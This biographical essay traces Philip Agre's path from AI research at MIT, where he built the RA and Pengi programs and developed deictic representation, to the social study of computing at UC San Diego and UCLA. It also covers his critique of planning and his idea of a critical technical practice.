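# Philip E. Agre: from artificial intelligence at MIT to the social study of computing at UCLA

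## Education, academic posts and the AI that Agre was taught

Philip E. Agre is an American social scientist of computing who began as an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. He wrote his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on how people and machines carry out everyday activities, and he helped develop a style of AI in which a program responds to its surroundings from moment to moment instead of planning its actions beforehand. He then left technical work and taught communication at the University of California, San Diego, and later information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he wrote about privacy, institutions and the Internet until 2009. Many people online knew him chiefly through the Red Rock Eater News Service, a mailing list he ran in the 1990s.

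Agre is unusual in having come to agree with AI's many critics in philosophy and the social sciences while building AI programs himself. In *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), the book that grew out of his thesis, he recalls paying the critics little attention at first. Then he tried to build models that seemed true to his own daily life, and "gradually concluded that the critics were right". The blog Omniorthogonal (2009) credited him with putting ideas from continental philosophy, sociology and anthropology, subjects "largely foreign to the culture of MIT", into terms that a technical person could follow.

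### Posts and dates

Agre's own accounts, together with dated messages and papers, give this outline of the career.

| Period | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| By 1978 | University of Maryland | Undergraduate in mathematics and computer science |
| Around 1980 to 1988 | MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Doctoral student |
| About 1988 to 1991 | Institute for Research on Learning | Postdoctoral researcher, briefly |
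| | University of Chicago; University of Sussex | Short-term teaching posts |
| 1991 to 1998 | University of California, San Diego | Department of Communication; assistant professor in 1994 |
| 1998 to 2009 | University of California, Los Angeles | Department of Information Studies; associate professor |

Agre went to college young, after a psychologist identified him as a mathematical prodigy. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, a memoir of his AI years, Agre (1997) describes starting in mathematics and drifting into computer science, partly because computing helped pay for school. In *Net Presence*, Agre (1994) recalls using the Arpanet, the US military research network that preceded the Internet, in 1978 through a "quasi-legitimate" dial-up account at the National Bureau of Standards. His college required few humanities courses, and he reached MIT knowing little besides mathematics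 and computers. Halfway through his first year there, he was so struck by this that he took a year off to travel and read, unsystematically and without a teacher.

Sources differ on the date of Agre's doctorate. He submitted *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988) on 12 October 1988 and afterwards gave 1988 as the year of the degree. MIT's catalogue lists the same work as Agre (1989), *The dynamic structure of everyday life*. The dates probably differ because MIT confers degrees only a few times a year, and a student who submits in October would normally graduate the following February.

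Biographers also disagree about who supervised Agre's thesis. Some say he passed from Michael Brady to the roboticist Rodney Brooks when Brady left MIT for Oxford, and others list both men as advisers. The title page lists only Brady as supervisor, with his Oxford professorship. Agre thanks Brooks for comments on drafts and describes him as the "stateside representative" of the committee; Patrick Winston was the third reader. Brooks may have done much of the day-to-day supervising in Massachusetts, but Brady kept formal responsibility. Agre credits Brady with making a "long and harrowing process intelligible". The thesis ends with stories about the Oxford robotics laboratory and the electric kettle in "my Oxford office", so Agre evidently worked there for a while.

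Agre then held a series of short-term jobs. In a self-introduction to an academic mailing list, Agre (1996) mentions a brief postdoctoral stay at the Institute for Research on Learning, a non-profit institute in California, and teaching at Chicago and at Sussex in England. He also held a postdoctoral fellowship from the National Academy of Education and the Spencer Foundation, awarded in 1990 for a project on technical language. The academy's page for the project (NAEd, *Rhetoric and Math in Technical Language*) lists his institution as UCLA. He had no post there in 1990, so the academy presumably filled in a later affiliation.

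Some biographies omit Agre's time at UC San Diego. The Washington Post's *He predicted the dark side of the Internet 30 years ago* (2021) describes him as a UCLA professor in 1994, when he was an assistant professor of communication at San Diego. This error places his best-known writing on privacy at the wrong university and in the wrong discipline.

Agre moved to Los Angeles in the summer of 1998. He used a San Diego address when he mailed out the introduction to *Computation and Human Experience* (1997) in September 1997, but this is weak evidence of where he was living, since he kept using the address for a time after he moved. Stanford's notice for a seminar on 1 May 1998, Agre's *The Architecture of Identity* (1998), is firmer evidence because it still lists him in San Diego's communication department. On 13 August, a mailing-list post by I Find Karma (1998), *Phil Agre talks more about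 disintermediation*, included a forwarder's assurance that Agre was "alive and well and living in Los Angeles". On 21 September, Khare (1998), in *Phil Agre*, told the same list that "Phil moved to UCLA" and linked to a paper on a UCLA server. Agre's *Visible Colleges* (1999), a draft from the following May, gives his address as the Department of Information Studies, and Elon University's *Agre, Phil* lists his rank there as associate professor.

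### The laboratory at MIT

The MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory drew part of its support from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the US Defense Department. A fellowship from the Fannie and John Hertz Foundation supported Agre for most of his time there, and ARPA paid him later. John Hertz, of the car-rental company, had left his fortune to support military research, and the fellowships were run largely by scientists who worked on nuclear weapons and missile defence at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Agre says in his thesis that the foundation paid for five and a half years, which he rounds to five in his memoir.

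By Agre's account, ARPA and the other military agencies that funded the AI laboratories left them almost entirely to themselves for more than twenty years. The Hertz Foundation made its fellows listen to lunchtime speeches by Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb, but it also knowingly supported students who opposed militarism. The foundation and ARPA kept paying Agre through many months when he was reading phenomenology (the philosophical description of experience as people live it) and literary theory alongside his technical work.

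Agre thought researchers and funders could leave one another alone because they already shared a picture of the world as one large technical system, with human beings as components, so he did not mistake this arrangement for independence. Students felt free to work on whatever they liked under broad headings such as vision, learning and planning, and the funding agencies could use the same words to explain why the work was relevant to defence. Agre wondered whether the Pentagon's growing interest in autonomous battlefield robots had made the laboratory more tolerant of his own odd project, but decided he could not know.

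The laboratory gave freedom to people it considered "smart", which included nearly everyone admitted to graduate study at MIT. A student in good standing could pursue a strange idea quite far, even if it worried the thesis committee. The community was small, and its members communicated mostly with one another, through internal reports, one large conference every two years and the Arpanet. Many students never learned how to write a journal article.

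Students learned that a result is a working program. In this culture, an idea was a way of building a system, and people told the history of the field as a succession of systems. Agre distinguishes two meanings of "working". In the narrow sense, a program works if it behaves as its mathematical specification requires, even if its parts have nonsense names. In the broad sense, which AI researchers cared about more, a program works only if they can also describe its operation in words like "plan", "learn" or "understand". Whether the description succeeds depends partly on whether other researchers accept it.

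Agre respected the rule. No argument can make a faulty method work, and he thought that discovering this late at night in the laboratory taught people something about reality that they would not learn from books. But the rule also meant that programmers had to settle many side issues arbitrarily to make anything run, and that people tended to ignore ideas that nobody could yet make run.

Agre's first years of research went badly. He wanted to do something new on how a machine could learn a concept from examples, but every attempt led back to the same scheme. The scheme arranges all the possible definitions of a concept from specific to general in a lattice, a mathematical structure in which any two definitions have a narrowest definition that covers both and a broadest one that falls under both. For instance, "block" is the narrowest definition that covers both "red block" and "blue block".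 The machine learns by moving up the lattice to a more general definition when the current one excludes an example of the concept, and down to a more specific one when it includes something it should not. Winston's research had implied this scheme in 1975, and others had since worked it out in full. Agre decided only much later that the scheme had seemed inevitable because of the methods he had been taught, rather than because of anything about concepts.

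### Planning

Agre eventually chose to argue with AI's theory of action. He writes in his thesis that his interest in action began with dissatisfaction at what his AI classes had taught him about it. They taught planning, a doctrine based on *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram.

Those three were rebelling against behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained conduct through observable stimuli and responses and distrusted talk of mental processes. Wartime engineering had given psychologists a way to return to the study of the mind. A device that aims a gun by repeatedly sensing the target and correcting its own position can be described as pursuing a goal, and nobody considers the device unscientific. Digital computers greatly widened the possibilities, because programmers could now build almost any process they could specify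 exactly.

Miller, Galanter and Pribram defined a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order of a series of operations. They hypothesized that a Plan is "essentially the same as a program for a computer". A creature executes a Plan when that Plan is controlling what it does, step by step.

"Hierarchical" means that each step of a Plan can itself be a smaller Plan. Agre gives the example of a morning spent on dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters. Following one branch further down produces something like this:

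- Spend the morning
  - Get dressed
  - Eat breakfast
    - Make toast
      - Take a slice from the bag
        - Extend the arm
        - Close the fingers
        - Lift
      - Put the slice in the toaster
      - Press the lever
    - Eat the toast
  - Answer letters

An agent executing this Plan finishes each branch before starting the next, much as a program waits for a subroutine to finish before carrying on. Its only physical actions are the items at the bottom of each branch, which for Miller and his colleagues would be something like single muscle movements. They never drew up a definitive list of these elementary actions, and most later researchers saw no need for one.

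The theory was more flexible than the tree suggests. Its inventors also used "Plan" for "a rough sketch of some course of action", like the main headings of an outline. A person could therefore begin the morning without having decided anything about toast, as long as the details of each step were settled by the time it came up. The structure of a Plan varied too. Sometimes it was a simple feedback loop, such as checking whether a nail is flush, hitting it if not, and checking again. At other times it resembled the tree diagram a linguist draws to break a sentence into phrases and words. AI researchers mostly adopted the tree version and made a plan into a structure of symbols in memory that worked very much like a program.

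Miller, Galanter and Pribram supposed that people mostly take their Plans from a store of old ones, and said little about how anyone makes a new one. AI researchers instead put great effort into programs that construct plans, and generally treated execution as the easy part. Agre thought the trouble lay in execution. Suppose an agent plans to make toast and finds the bread bag empty. It presumably chose toast for reasons, such as hunger and a shortage of time, that would apply equally well to cereal. But the part that carries out the plan, which Agre calls a "dumb executive", has only the list of steps and little access to the reasoning behind them. The planner can try to foresee the empty bag and include a branch for it, or it can be called again to make a new plan, but many other things can go wrong in a kitchen.

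Agre found a general view of human life behind the technical proposals, and he summarised it in three claims. The first is that people's activity is organised only because they have built and used a symbolic representation of it. The second is that contingency, meaning whatever the plan did not provide for, is marginal. The third is that the world is "fundamentally hostile", so living in it means solving one problem after another. In his thesis, Agre rejects all three and instead describes life as improvisation in a mostly routine and friendly world.

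In his thesis, Agre argues that all AI researchers shared this view, some openly and the rest by continuing to use its vocabulary. The claim about the rest is an interpretation, and a researcher who only wanted a robot to stack blocks could reasonably have objected to it. Agre did not deny that people make plans. In a memo of September 1988, *What are plans for?*, Agre and his closest collaborator, fellow student David Chapman, compared two accounts of plan use (Agre and Chapman, 1988). They rejected the view that using a plan means executing an "effective procedure", a recipe so explicit that a machine can follow it without judgement. They thought using a plan was more like following instructions in ordinary language, which leave a good deal to the person who follows them.

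The theory was also hard to argue against because researchers used "plan" in an exact sense when writing programs and in an almost unlimited sense when describing people, so any orderly behaviour could count as the execution of a plan. To colleagues, someone who denied that people live by plans in the exact sense seemed to be denying that there was any order in what people do. In his thesis, Agre quotes a remark about planning, that "the alternatives are not yet clear", from the summary of a recent workshop discussion. At MIT, anyone who claimed to have an alternative would have to show it running on a computer.

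## The doctoral thesis and the programs RA and Pengi

Agre began by looking for examples of real planning in his own daily life, filling notebooks with episodes such as washing the dishes, taking out the rubbish and walking to the subway. He wrote down everything he could remember of an episode and invented names for whatever seemed relevant to a technical problem. He called the method "intermediation" because the names worked best at a middle level of abstraction. "Hassle", for example, was his name for a small trouble that keeps recurring in a routine, such as cutlery sliding into the waste-disposal unit during the washing-up. Once he had written out one hassle in full, he started noticing similar ones in unrelated activities. He kept this up for a couple of years and discussed it all with Chapman, who helped develop the method and was one of the few people willing to listen to his explanations.

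In *The Structures of Everyday Life*, Agre (1985) describes coming home at night to a kitchen full of cockroaches, which he killed with a propane torch. The torch lit only when its knob was at On, the middle of three positions. He could not see the knob in the dark, and if he switched on the light first, the cockroaches scattered. He eventually learned to turn the knob all the way to Off and then back one click. The next morning, while squeezing a large car into a small space with no time to look at the gear lever, he pushed the lever all the way to Park and then one notch to Reverse. In 1985 Agre still explained such tricks by what was in his head, supposing that the knob and the lever both fell under an abstract mental model of a scale with fixed steps, in a lattice like the one that had frustrated his work on concept learning.

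He and Chapman soon began looking for the order in daily life outside the head as well. Chapman's favourite source of examples was breakfast, and in *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain* he told the podcaster Brian Marick about the mismatched bowls in a graduate-student household. Someone takes a good bowl from near the top of the stack, uses it, washes it and puts it back on top. The bowls that nobody likes sink as others land above them. After a party the bowls go back in any order, but over the following weeks the good ones rise to the top again. This happens without anyone deciding to sort the bowls or needing to notice.

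Agre called such a recurring pattern of interaction a "routine". In *Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity* (1986), which Chapman later put online with comments, the two men argued that people often take part in routines without representing them. Someone vacuuming a dining room may alternate between moving chairs and cleaning without thinking of it that way. Once he does, it may occur to him to move all the chairs first. On this account, describing a routine helps a person to change it.

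The evidence for this was a large collection of anecdotes, mostly about graduate students. The example of the bowls shows that order can arise without a plan, but not how much of life is ordered that way. Agre accepted this limit. He told readers of his thesis that they did not have to believe his stories, which were meant to sharpen intuitions. He said the test of an engineering proposal was whether it worked.

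In the thesis, Agre set a "situated activity" view against the planning view. He argued that everyday life has an order that does not come from anyone's representation of it. People improvise, deciding again at each moment what to do, which they can do because the world is mostly benign and familiar. Things tend to stay where people put them, and other people help to keep shared places in order. In Agre's sense of "routine", even a new activity is almost wholly routine, rather than a break from mechanical repetition. Someone cooking an unfamiliar dish still reaches, stirs and looks around in ways practised for years. The technical argument depends on this claim. Deciding afresh at every moment seems to require an impossible amount of computation, but an agent that has done nearly all the reasoning before can store it and reuse it.

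### Running arguments and RA

Agre wrote his first program, RA, to try this out. RA moves a simulated hand among four lettered blocks on a table, in the kind of miniature world that planning researchers had long used. It chooses each movement by what Agre called a running argument. One rule might propose moving the hand left, and another might object that the hand would knock over a tower. The words are metaphors, since each rule simply adds an entry to a database when it finds certain other entries there. A central rule then settles the matter:

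> take(*a*) if propose(*a*), unless there is some reason *r* for which take(object(*a*, *r*))

A proposed action *a* goes ahead unless an objection to it is accepted. An objection is itself a proposal, so it stands unless an objection to it is accepted in turn. Agre illustrated this with a joke. One rule proposes robbing a bank because there is money in it. Another objects that this would be wrong. A third objects to that objection, on the grounds that practical arguments should outrank moral ones. No rule objects to the third, so the moral objection fails and the robbery goes ahead.

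Agre adapted the scheme from the AI researcher Jon Doyle, who had devised it as a model of people struggling with big decisions. The scheme suited improvisation because no rule had to be right in every case. Agre could write a rule for the typical case and add objections later, when he or a friend watching the program saw it do something silly.

Each decision lasts for only one tick of the program's clock. At the next tick RA must make the decision again, and if the reasons for moving the hand left no longer hold, the hand stops. Running all the rules from scratch at every tick would have been far too slow, because each run took about five minutes and Agre wanted ten decisions a second.

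His solution was dependency maintenance. When a rule first fires, RA records the inference as a simulated logic gate, with the reasons as inputs and the conclusion as output. An ordinary rule becomes an AND gate, which is on only when all its inputs are on. A rule containing "unless" becomes an AND gate with an inverted input for each objection, so an accepted objection turns it off. The conclusion then switches on and off with its reasons, and the rule never has to fire again for the same case. Because the gates all work in parallel, even a long chain of reasoning takes very little time.

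In his main demonstration, Agre gave RA the task of putting block B on block C. On the first tick, RA fired 229 rules to break the task into steps and start the hand towards B. It fired eight rules on the second tick and none on the next three. The hand kept moving down because the argument for doing so still held, and the gates now supplied that argument. When the hand touched B, 89 rules fired, which led RA to grasp the block. Another 116 fired to start carrying B towards C.

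At every tick, RA had been accepting two proposals, to move B up because it had to end up above C, and to move it left because C lay to the left. RA steered badly, and B bumped into the side of C. The collision set off 124 rules, some of which produced an objection to moving left, because the hand should not push the block it was trying to reach. The objection stopped the leftward movement but not the upward one, so B slid up the side of C. Once B was clear, the objection no longer applied, and the proposal to move left, which had been there all along, took effect again. No one had planned the detour. RA fired 38 more rules as it finished.

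Agre then put the blocks back and set the same task. This time RA fired one rule, because the sudden return of the blocks had confused it, and repeated every movement, including the collision. He wrote that it was doing "the same dumb thing much more efficiently". He mainly wanted to know whether the stored reasoning would help with other tasks, so he tried several, starting each time with the network of gates from the first run. One task was to put B on a different block, D, and another was the original task with new letters on the blocks.

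| Moment in the task | B on C, first run | B on D | F on G (same task, new letters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 229 rules | 34 rules | 159 rules |
| Hand reaches the block | 89 | 1 | 45 |
| Hand starts to carry the block | 116 | 85 | 64 |
| Block hits an obstacle | 124 | no collision | 96 |

Once RA had learned to pick up B, it needed only one new rule to pick up B for another purpose. But changing the blocks' letters, which should have made no difference, forced it to redo half or more of its reasoning at each of these moments. A rule about grasping had to fire again for every new block, and a rule about one block touching another had to fire again for every ordered pair, of which a hundred blocks make 9,900. Agre thought RA would perform worst on an assembly line, where it would build new circuits for every item and never use them again.

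The program had other faults. In one test the hand and blocks drifted up and off the screen because Agre had written no rule to stop them. But he thought the problem with names was more fundamental. At every tick RA received a complete description of its world in which each object already had a name, and no real eye or camera supplies that. He suspected that planning researchers had overlooked the problem partly because their diagrams showed blocks with letters printed on them.

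### Deictic representation

Agre's answer was to stop giving each object its own name. A conventional program might call Monday's cup CUP-37 and Tuesday's CUP-38, but a deictic representation treats each as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. This description is indexical, which means that what it refers to depends on who is drinking and when, like the words "I" and "now". It is also functional, because it identifies the cup by its role in what the agent is doing. What an agent knows about what to do when the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty therefore applies to any cup it uses, and it doesn't need to match a general rule to a particular object. Agre and Chapman first called these representations "indexical-functional". Chapman told Marick that he suggested "deictic", a term from linguistics, because it was easier to say.

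The long hyphenated phrases are labels for the theorist's convenience, and Agre did not think that agents have them in their heads. A cup is the-cup-I-am-drinking-from because of a continuing causal connection between it and the agent. Agre kept his cup on a coaster to his left, reached for it there, looked at it as he put it down and took it to the kitchen to wash. As long as he kept up these habits, he never had to work out which cup was his.

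Representing things by their roles has a drawback, which Agre illustrated with a story about a café. A breeze was lifting his newspaper, so he put his coffee mug on it. Later he picked up the mug to drink, and the paper started to blow away. The mug had two roles, and he had forgotten that they belonged to one object. He did not deny that people sometimes need to keep track of a particular individual, but he thought proper names were a complicated achievement of language and a poor foundation for a theory of action.

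### Pengi

Agre wrote RA himself, but Pengi was mainly Chapman's work. In the thesis, Agre says that the two of them wrote Pengi, "though principally Chapman", and he later recalled joining in only towards the end. He had been despairing over his own attempts to build a second program when Chapman "saved my life by writing Pengi". The ideas are harder to credit to one man, because Pengi's circuits settle conflicts between possible actions in much the same way as RA's rules, and the two men had developed their view of activity together over several years. They would have liked to simulate making breakfast but could not do it justice. Chapman suggested a video game instead, and Agre took some time to accept the idea.

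The game was Pengo, an arcade game that Chapman recreated from memory. Bees chase the player's penguin around a board scattered with ice cubes. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it, and the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube into it. The bees move partly at random, which quickly spoils any detailed plan.

Pengi has a visual system and a central system. The visual system has six markers, each of which can follow an object across the screen. One stays on the penguin, one on the bee that currently matters most, and another moves among the other bees in case one becomes more dangerous or easier to attack. About twenty visual operations determine simple facts about the marked objects, such as whether two of them are in line or whether the space between them is clear. Agre and Chapman based this design on psychological research into human visual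 attention, but they simulated the early stages of vision, so Pengi reads the positions of objects from the game program instead of finding them in an image.

The central system is a network of several hundred logic gates. At each tick it receives answers from the visual system, and its outputs set the joystick and button and determine the next visual operations. The network stores nothing, but Pengi as a whole has a little memory because the markers stay on their objects and each tick's answers remain available for one more tick.

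Suppose the penguin, an ice cube and a bee are in a straight line, with the cube in the middle. The penguin and the bee move at the same speed, so whichever is closer will reach the cube first and can kick it at the other. Pengi marks the objects and compares the distances. If the bee is closer, the cube is a threat and the penguin must get out of the way. If the penguin is closer, the same cube is a weapon, and the penguin runs up and kicks it. Pengi doesn't need to identify the cube as cube 12 or cube 217, and it compares the distances again at every tick in case the bee moves.

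The case is harder when no cube is in line with the bee. The penguin can sometimes kick one cube so that it slides into a second and stops directly below the bee, then go round beneath the first cube and kick it upwards. A planning program would carry this out as four steps: go to the cube, kick it, go to its other side and kick it again. It would make the last kick because it had reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because a cube, a bee and the penguin are in the right positions, however they got there. If the bee flies off after the first kick, the positions no longer fit and Pengi does something else.

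Pengi still needs some foresight, since the first kick is pointless without the second. The visual system provides part of it by tracing the cube's path to find where it will stop. The rest came from Agre and Chapman, who thought of the trick beforehand and built circuits to recognise when to use it. Someone could therefore call the network itself a plan, though Agre replied that this would stretch the word until it was almost useless. The circuits contain no list of steps for the program to follow, but Pengi uses tactics that its programmers invented, and it cannot invent its own.

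Agre, who counted himself a beginner, rated Pengi "a little better than I am". It won from time to time. Chapman, an expert player, told Marick that Pengi could follow more moving objects than people can but played much worse than a reasonably competent human. Chapman and Agre had given it only a few routines and expected to add many more after publishing their first paper on it, but they abandoned it because Agre had to finish his doctorate and Chapman wanted to take the research elsewhere. These are players' impressions, not measurements, but by both accounts Pengi could play a complicated, fast-moving game without planning, though not especially well.

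Agre and Chapman built Pengi without plans, but they never thought that people could do without them. In their memo on plans, they describe giving three people directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. The one-sentence directions left out a fence that people had to walk round and a car park that they might mistake for a turning, and named a street that had no sign at the crossing. All three people arrived without difficulty, because they combined the directions with what they could see and what they already knew about cities. Agre and Chapman concluded that a plan is one resource among several for deciding what to do. They thought that Pengi might need to consult such a plan if Pengo were harder, but they had only begun to work on how a program could do so.

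### Criticisms of the programs

Agre himself later made one of the most damaging criticisms in his memoir. He observed that both programs had a view of their worlds from above, as if from infinitely far away, and touched them only through a cartoon hand or a cartoon penguin. A person in a kitchen has most of the room out of sight or out of reach, which narrows down what matters. Pengi had no body to limit it in this way, so everything on the screen might be relevant at any time, and it constantly had to rush to move its few markers to the right objects. It could keep track of a particular bee only by following it continuously, much as RA had relied on names. Agre concluded that Pengi was not the clear alternative to conventional AI that he and Chapman had hoped for.

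A human player also sees the whole board, so it was fair for Pengi to see it. The criticism applies to the choice of a video game as a model of everyday life, and Agre had conceded in the thesis that the program proved nothing about making breakfast. He did not regard either program as a failure. Each had introduced methods that others might use, and he thought their difficulties were instructive.

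Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who drew on Martin Heidegger, made a different objection in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007). He argued that deictic representations still turn relevance into an object. For Heidegger, a carpenter absorbed in hammering is drawn to act by the situation, without first identifying a hammer and then noting what it is for. Pengi, by contrast, detects that something is the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking and produces the response its circuits prescribe.

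Agre could answer that a deictic entity is a changing relationship between an agent and a thing, not an object stored in the head. This is a fair defence of the theory but a weaker defence of the program, because Agre and Chapman decided in advance which relationships Pengi could detect. Agre admitted that if the bees changed their behaviour substantially, Pengi could not form the new representations it would need. He left the question of how an agent might learn such representations to later research.

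The philosopher Jethro Masís went further in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, an article from 2014 that reappeared on a preprint server in December 2025. He argued that no one can program human openness to the world, the way in which things come to matter to people. Neither RA nor Pengi could disprove this, but Agre had not built them to reproduce human beings, which he doubted was possible. He built models to find out which features of human activity are essential to any agent that has to get things done. Masís's argument is about what programmers can write down, so it also leaves open what a machine might learn for itself, and neither program was designed to learn new ways of acting.

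## Trying to reform AI, and leaving it

Agre began to doubt the planning view before he could explain his doubts to anyone. He had developed a large vocabulary in his notebooks, but hardly anyone else shared it. He looked for words in other fields, starting with people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI. Among them were Dreyfus and Lucy Suchman. Suchman studied how people communicate with machines and took an anthropologist's approach to human action. The two started him reading Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) and *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel examined how people produce order in everyday activity, moment by moment.

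### Reading Heidegger and Garfinkel

In his memoir, Agre recalls finding both books impenetrable. They are hard for anyone, but he was also reading them as specifications for machines. His training had taught him that language is either exactly formalised or hopelessly vague, and that his job was to make the vague kind exact. Read this way, phenomenology seems to describe an impossible mechanism, and Agre notes that many technical people have thought it sounded like mysticism. He showed the same habit in the abstract of his 1985 paper, where he offered computation as "an observation vocabulary for introspection" that people could use to uncover their models of their own activities.

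Then, for reasons he later forgot, it occurred to him to stop translating these languages and learn them on their own terms. He came to read the two books as accounts of what ordinary activity is like for the person engaged in it. For a while he used their vocabulary without knowing what sort of meaning it had, and he remembered the "vertigo". He took a long time to feel that a description of experience could be precise, because its precision is a matter of degree, whereas a single gap ruins a formal proof.

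Agre drew on Heidegger to explain why the planning view seems so natural. People hardly notice everyday things such as traffic, paperwork and celery while all goes well. They notice an object when it is broken, missing or the wrong size. The stories people tell about their lives therefore greatly overrepresent problems, which makes it easy to believe that life is a series of problems that call for thinking and planning. Agre admits in his book that this account is hard to evaluate and might be a "just-so story", but he kept it because it suggested where to look for technical difficulties that AI researchers had missed.

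Suchman's influence is easier to trace in the technical work. Agre credits her *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) with the idea that a plan is one resource among many for deciding what to do, and he and Chapman defended that idea in their memo on directions to the subway. Dreyfus mattered more as a guide to Heidegger, since he and Agre criticized different aspects of AI. In the preface to the book, Agre explains that Dreyfus and other critics concentrated on language and rules, while he cared about action, representation and people's relations with their physical surroundings. Philosophers had already argued that people are involved in the world rather than shut up inside their minds, and Agre wanted to "argue it technologically".

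Dreyfus also learned from Agre. As Masís recounts, Dreyfus had understood Heidegger's "equipment" as a class of objects with functions. In a 2007 article, he credited Agre with seeing that, for Heidegger, a tool in use is less a thing than an opportunity to act. In the same article, he objected to deictic representation and called Agre's version of Heideggerian AI a "dead end".

Masís doubts that Agre ever stopped translating. He argues that Agre took a few parts of the first division of *Being and Time*, mainly those about practical activity, and put them into terms that suited cognitive science. Heidegger had warned against this reading, telling his students that it had never occurred to him to claim that the essence of human beings lies in knowing how to handle knives and forks or use the tram. Masís is probably right about Heidegger, but this is a limited objection to Agre, who used phenomenology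 to improve his intuitions and accepted that better descriptions of everyday life cannot disprove a technical idea.

Agre had a second breakthrough when he first tried to read *The Archaeology of Knowledge* by the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault. Foucault suggested that a historian studying two opposing schools of thought can ask whether both belong to a single intellectual formation, and how it arose, without deciding which school is right. Agre applied this to behaviourism and cognitivism, the school that explains behaviour by processes in the mind. In his book, he describes Miller, Galanter and Pribram as swinging from behaviourism to the opposite extreme, the view that organised activity comes from executing a mental structure. If those are the only two positions, anyone who denies planning must be a behaviourist, which is roughly how Agre sounded to his colleagues.

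Agre gave the name "mentalism" to AI's way of explaining behaviour by processes inside the head. His alternative, "interactionism", explains behaviour by patterns of interaction between an agent and its world. Foucault's theory of intellectual history was the first he could use, though he did not claim it was the best, because its concern with structure resembled the technical thinking he was trying to escape.

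### The two meanings of "planning"

Once he could look at AI's ideas from a distance, Agre asked why AI researchers found them so hard to doubt. In the memoir, he attributes this to their vocabulary. A word like "planning" needs a formal definition before anyone can program it, but it also needs its everyday meaning, because a researcher who described a program entirely in invented words would not seem to have achieved much.

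The problem arises when researchers apply the word "planning" to people instead of programs, because nothing then limits what it covers. They can take any regularity in what someone does, divide it into units, call the units "primitive actions" and suppose that a planner assembled them. Agre points out that this is just how they use the word, not a hypothesis they are testing. They use "knowledge" the same way, taking any lasting skill to show that a person has some.

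Agre thought this looseness was useful to the field, and he did not accuse anyone of deception. It let researchers carry a technique from one subject to another. A method for backtracking (undoing an earlier choice that has worked out badly) might begin in research on storytelling programs and move on to automated design, medical diagnosis or the planning of shopping trips. But the same looseness made a denial of planning sound like a denial of all order. It also defeated critics who built programs without plans, because they would be told that their programs could count as executing plans and so were nothing new.

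The debate over Pengi lends this some support. Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* replied to Matthew Ginsberg's article "Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea". A universal plan specifies in advance what an agent should do in every situation it might meet. Ginsberg extended his analysis of these plans to several other systems, including Pengi, and so treated a program built to do without plans as similar to one kind of plan. This does not make Ginsberg wrong, because Agre and Chapman had also settled Pengi's responses in advance, and an objection to doing that applies whether or not the circuits are called a plan.

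Agre acknowledged that when AI researchers dismiss an innovation as nothing radically new, they will be right in some ways and wrong in others, and that working out which takes tremendous effort. His evidence is uneven. He shows in detail how Miller, Galanter and Pribram shift between a strict and a loose sense of "Plan", but he relies mostly on his own experience for how researchers talked in the 1980s.

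### "Build something better"

Colleagues routinely replied to Agre that if his alternative was so good, he would use it to write programs that solved problems better than anybody else's, and then everybody would believe him. For years he felt that this was wrong but couldn't say why.

By 1997 Agre had several answers to the demand that critics present a working alternative. A field needs room to discuss its own methods, and if every paper must present a new working system, many valuable criticisms will go unpublished. He also thought that AI researchers switched between science and engineering without noticing. Their claims about knowledge, learning and language looked scientific and invited objections about evidence. But when a critic said that a program misrepresented human learning, most of them answered as engineers, for whom only usefulness matters. They would explain that the program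 showed learning in general, not human learning in particular, and then go back to comparing it with people. Agre made an exception for the group around Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie Mellon. Finally, the demand for a working alternative forced critics to express their disagreement in the vocabulary they disagreed with.

The point about science and engineering is the most convincing. How well a program played Pengo would not show whether people need plans. But Agre was also making engineering proposals, which he thought should be judged by whether they worked. Pengi was a mediocre player, so by that test his colleagues had some grounds for criticism.

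Agre lists four obstacles that face anyone who tries to build an alternative. His own programs ran into all of them.

1. Researchers have to notice the assumptions behind existing practice, which may lie in its metaphors or the conventions of its papers. Agre needed a few years' distance to see that RA and Pengi both viewed their worlds from above.
2. They have to turn a new intuition into a new way of building things. Agre spent many months going back and forth between his notes on everyday life and ideas for a program.
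3. They have to stop other people from absorbing the new method into old categories such as "planning".
4. They need several new methods at once, because any worthwhile system combines many, and borrowed ones tend to pull the new one back towards the old ideas. Agre and Chapman wanted to simulate breakfast and settled for a video game.

He met the third obstacle again in a published exchange with Terry Winograd, another dissident from AI, who was developing his alternative outside the field. Each argued, Agre in 1994 and Winograd in 1995, that the other's technical ideas were less new than the rhetoric around them suggested. Agre concluded, "We are both right". He conceded that both projects were technically incremental advances, as AI people had said all along, and asked that the philosophical analysis count as a contribution in its own right. This position was fair, but it made AI researchers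 harder to persuade. If the programs could not establish the interactionist view by themselves, Agre had to rely on descriptions and arguments, the kind of evidence those researchers trusted least.

### Critical technical practice

Agre thought AI needed a "critical technical practice", which he defined in the preface to the book as technical work that includes critical reflection on itself. He argued that mistaken ideas about human nature lead to recurring technical difficulties, so criticizing the ideas can help researchers understand the difficulties. He thought this held even for engineers who borrow ideas about people only for inspiration.

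When Agre first tried to reform AI, he believed in revolutions and thought he could replace mentalism with interactionism, then rebuild everything on top of it. He gave this up because he concluded that nobody can leave a discipline's culture by choosing to. He wrote in the memoir that he could no more do so than "simply decide to stop being American and start being Thai". His training had left him with habits of thought and ways of framing questions that he was only partly aware of, and they would turn up in anything he built.

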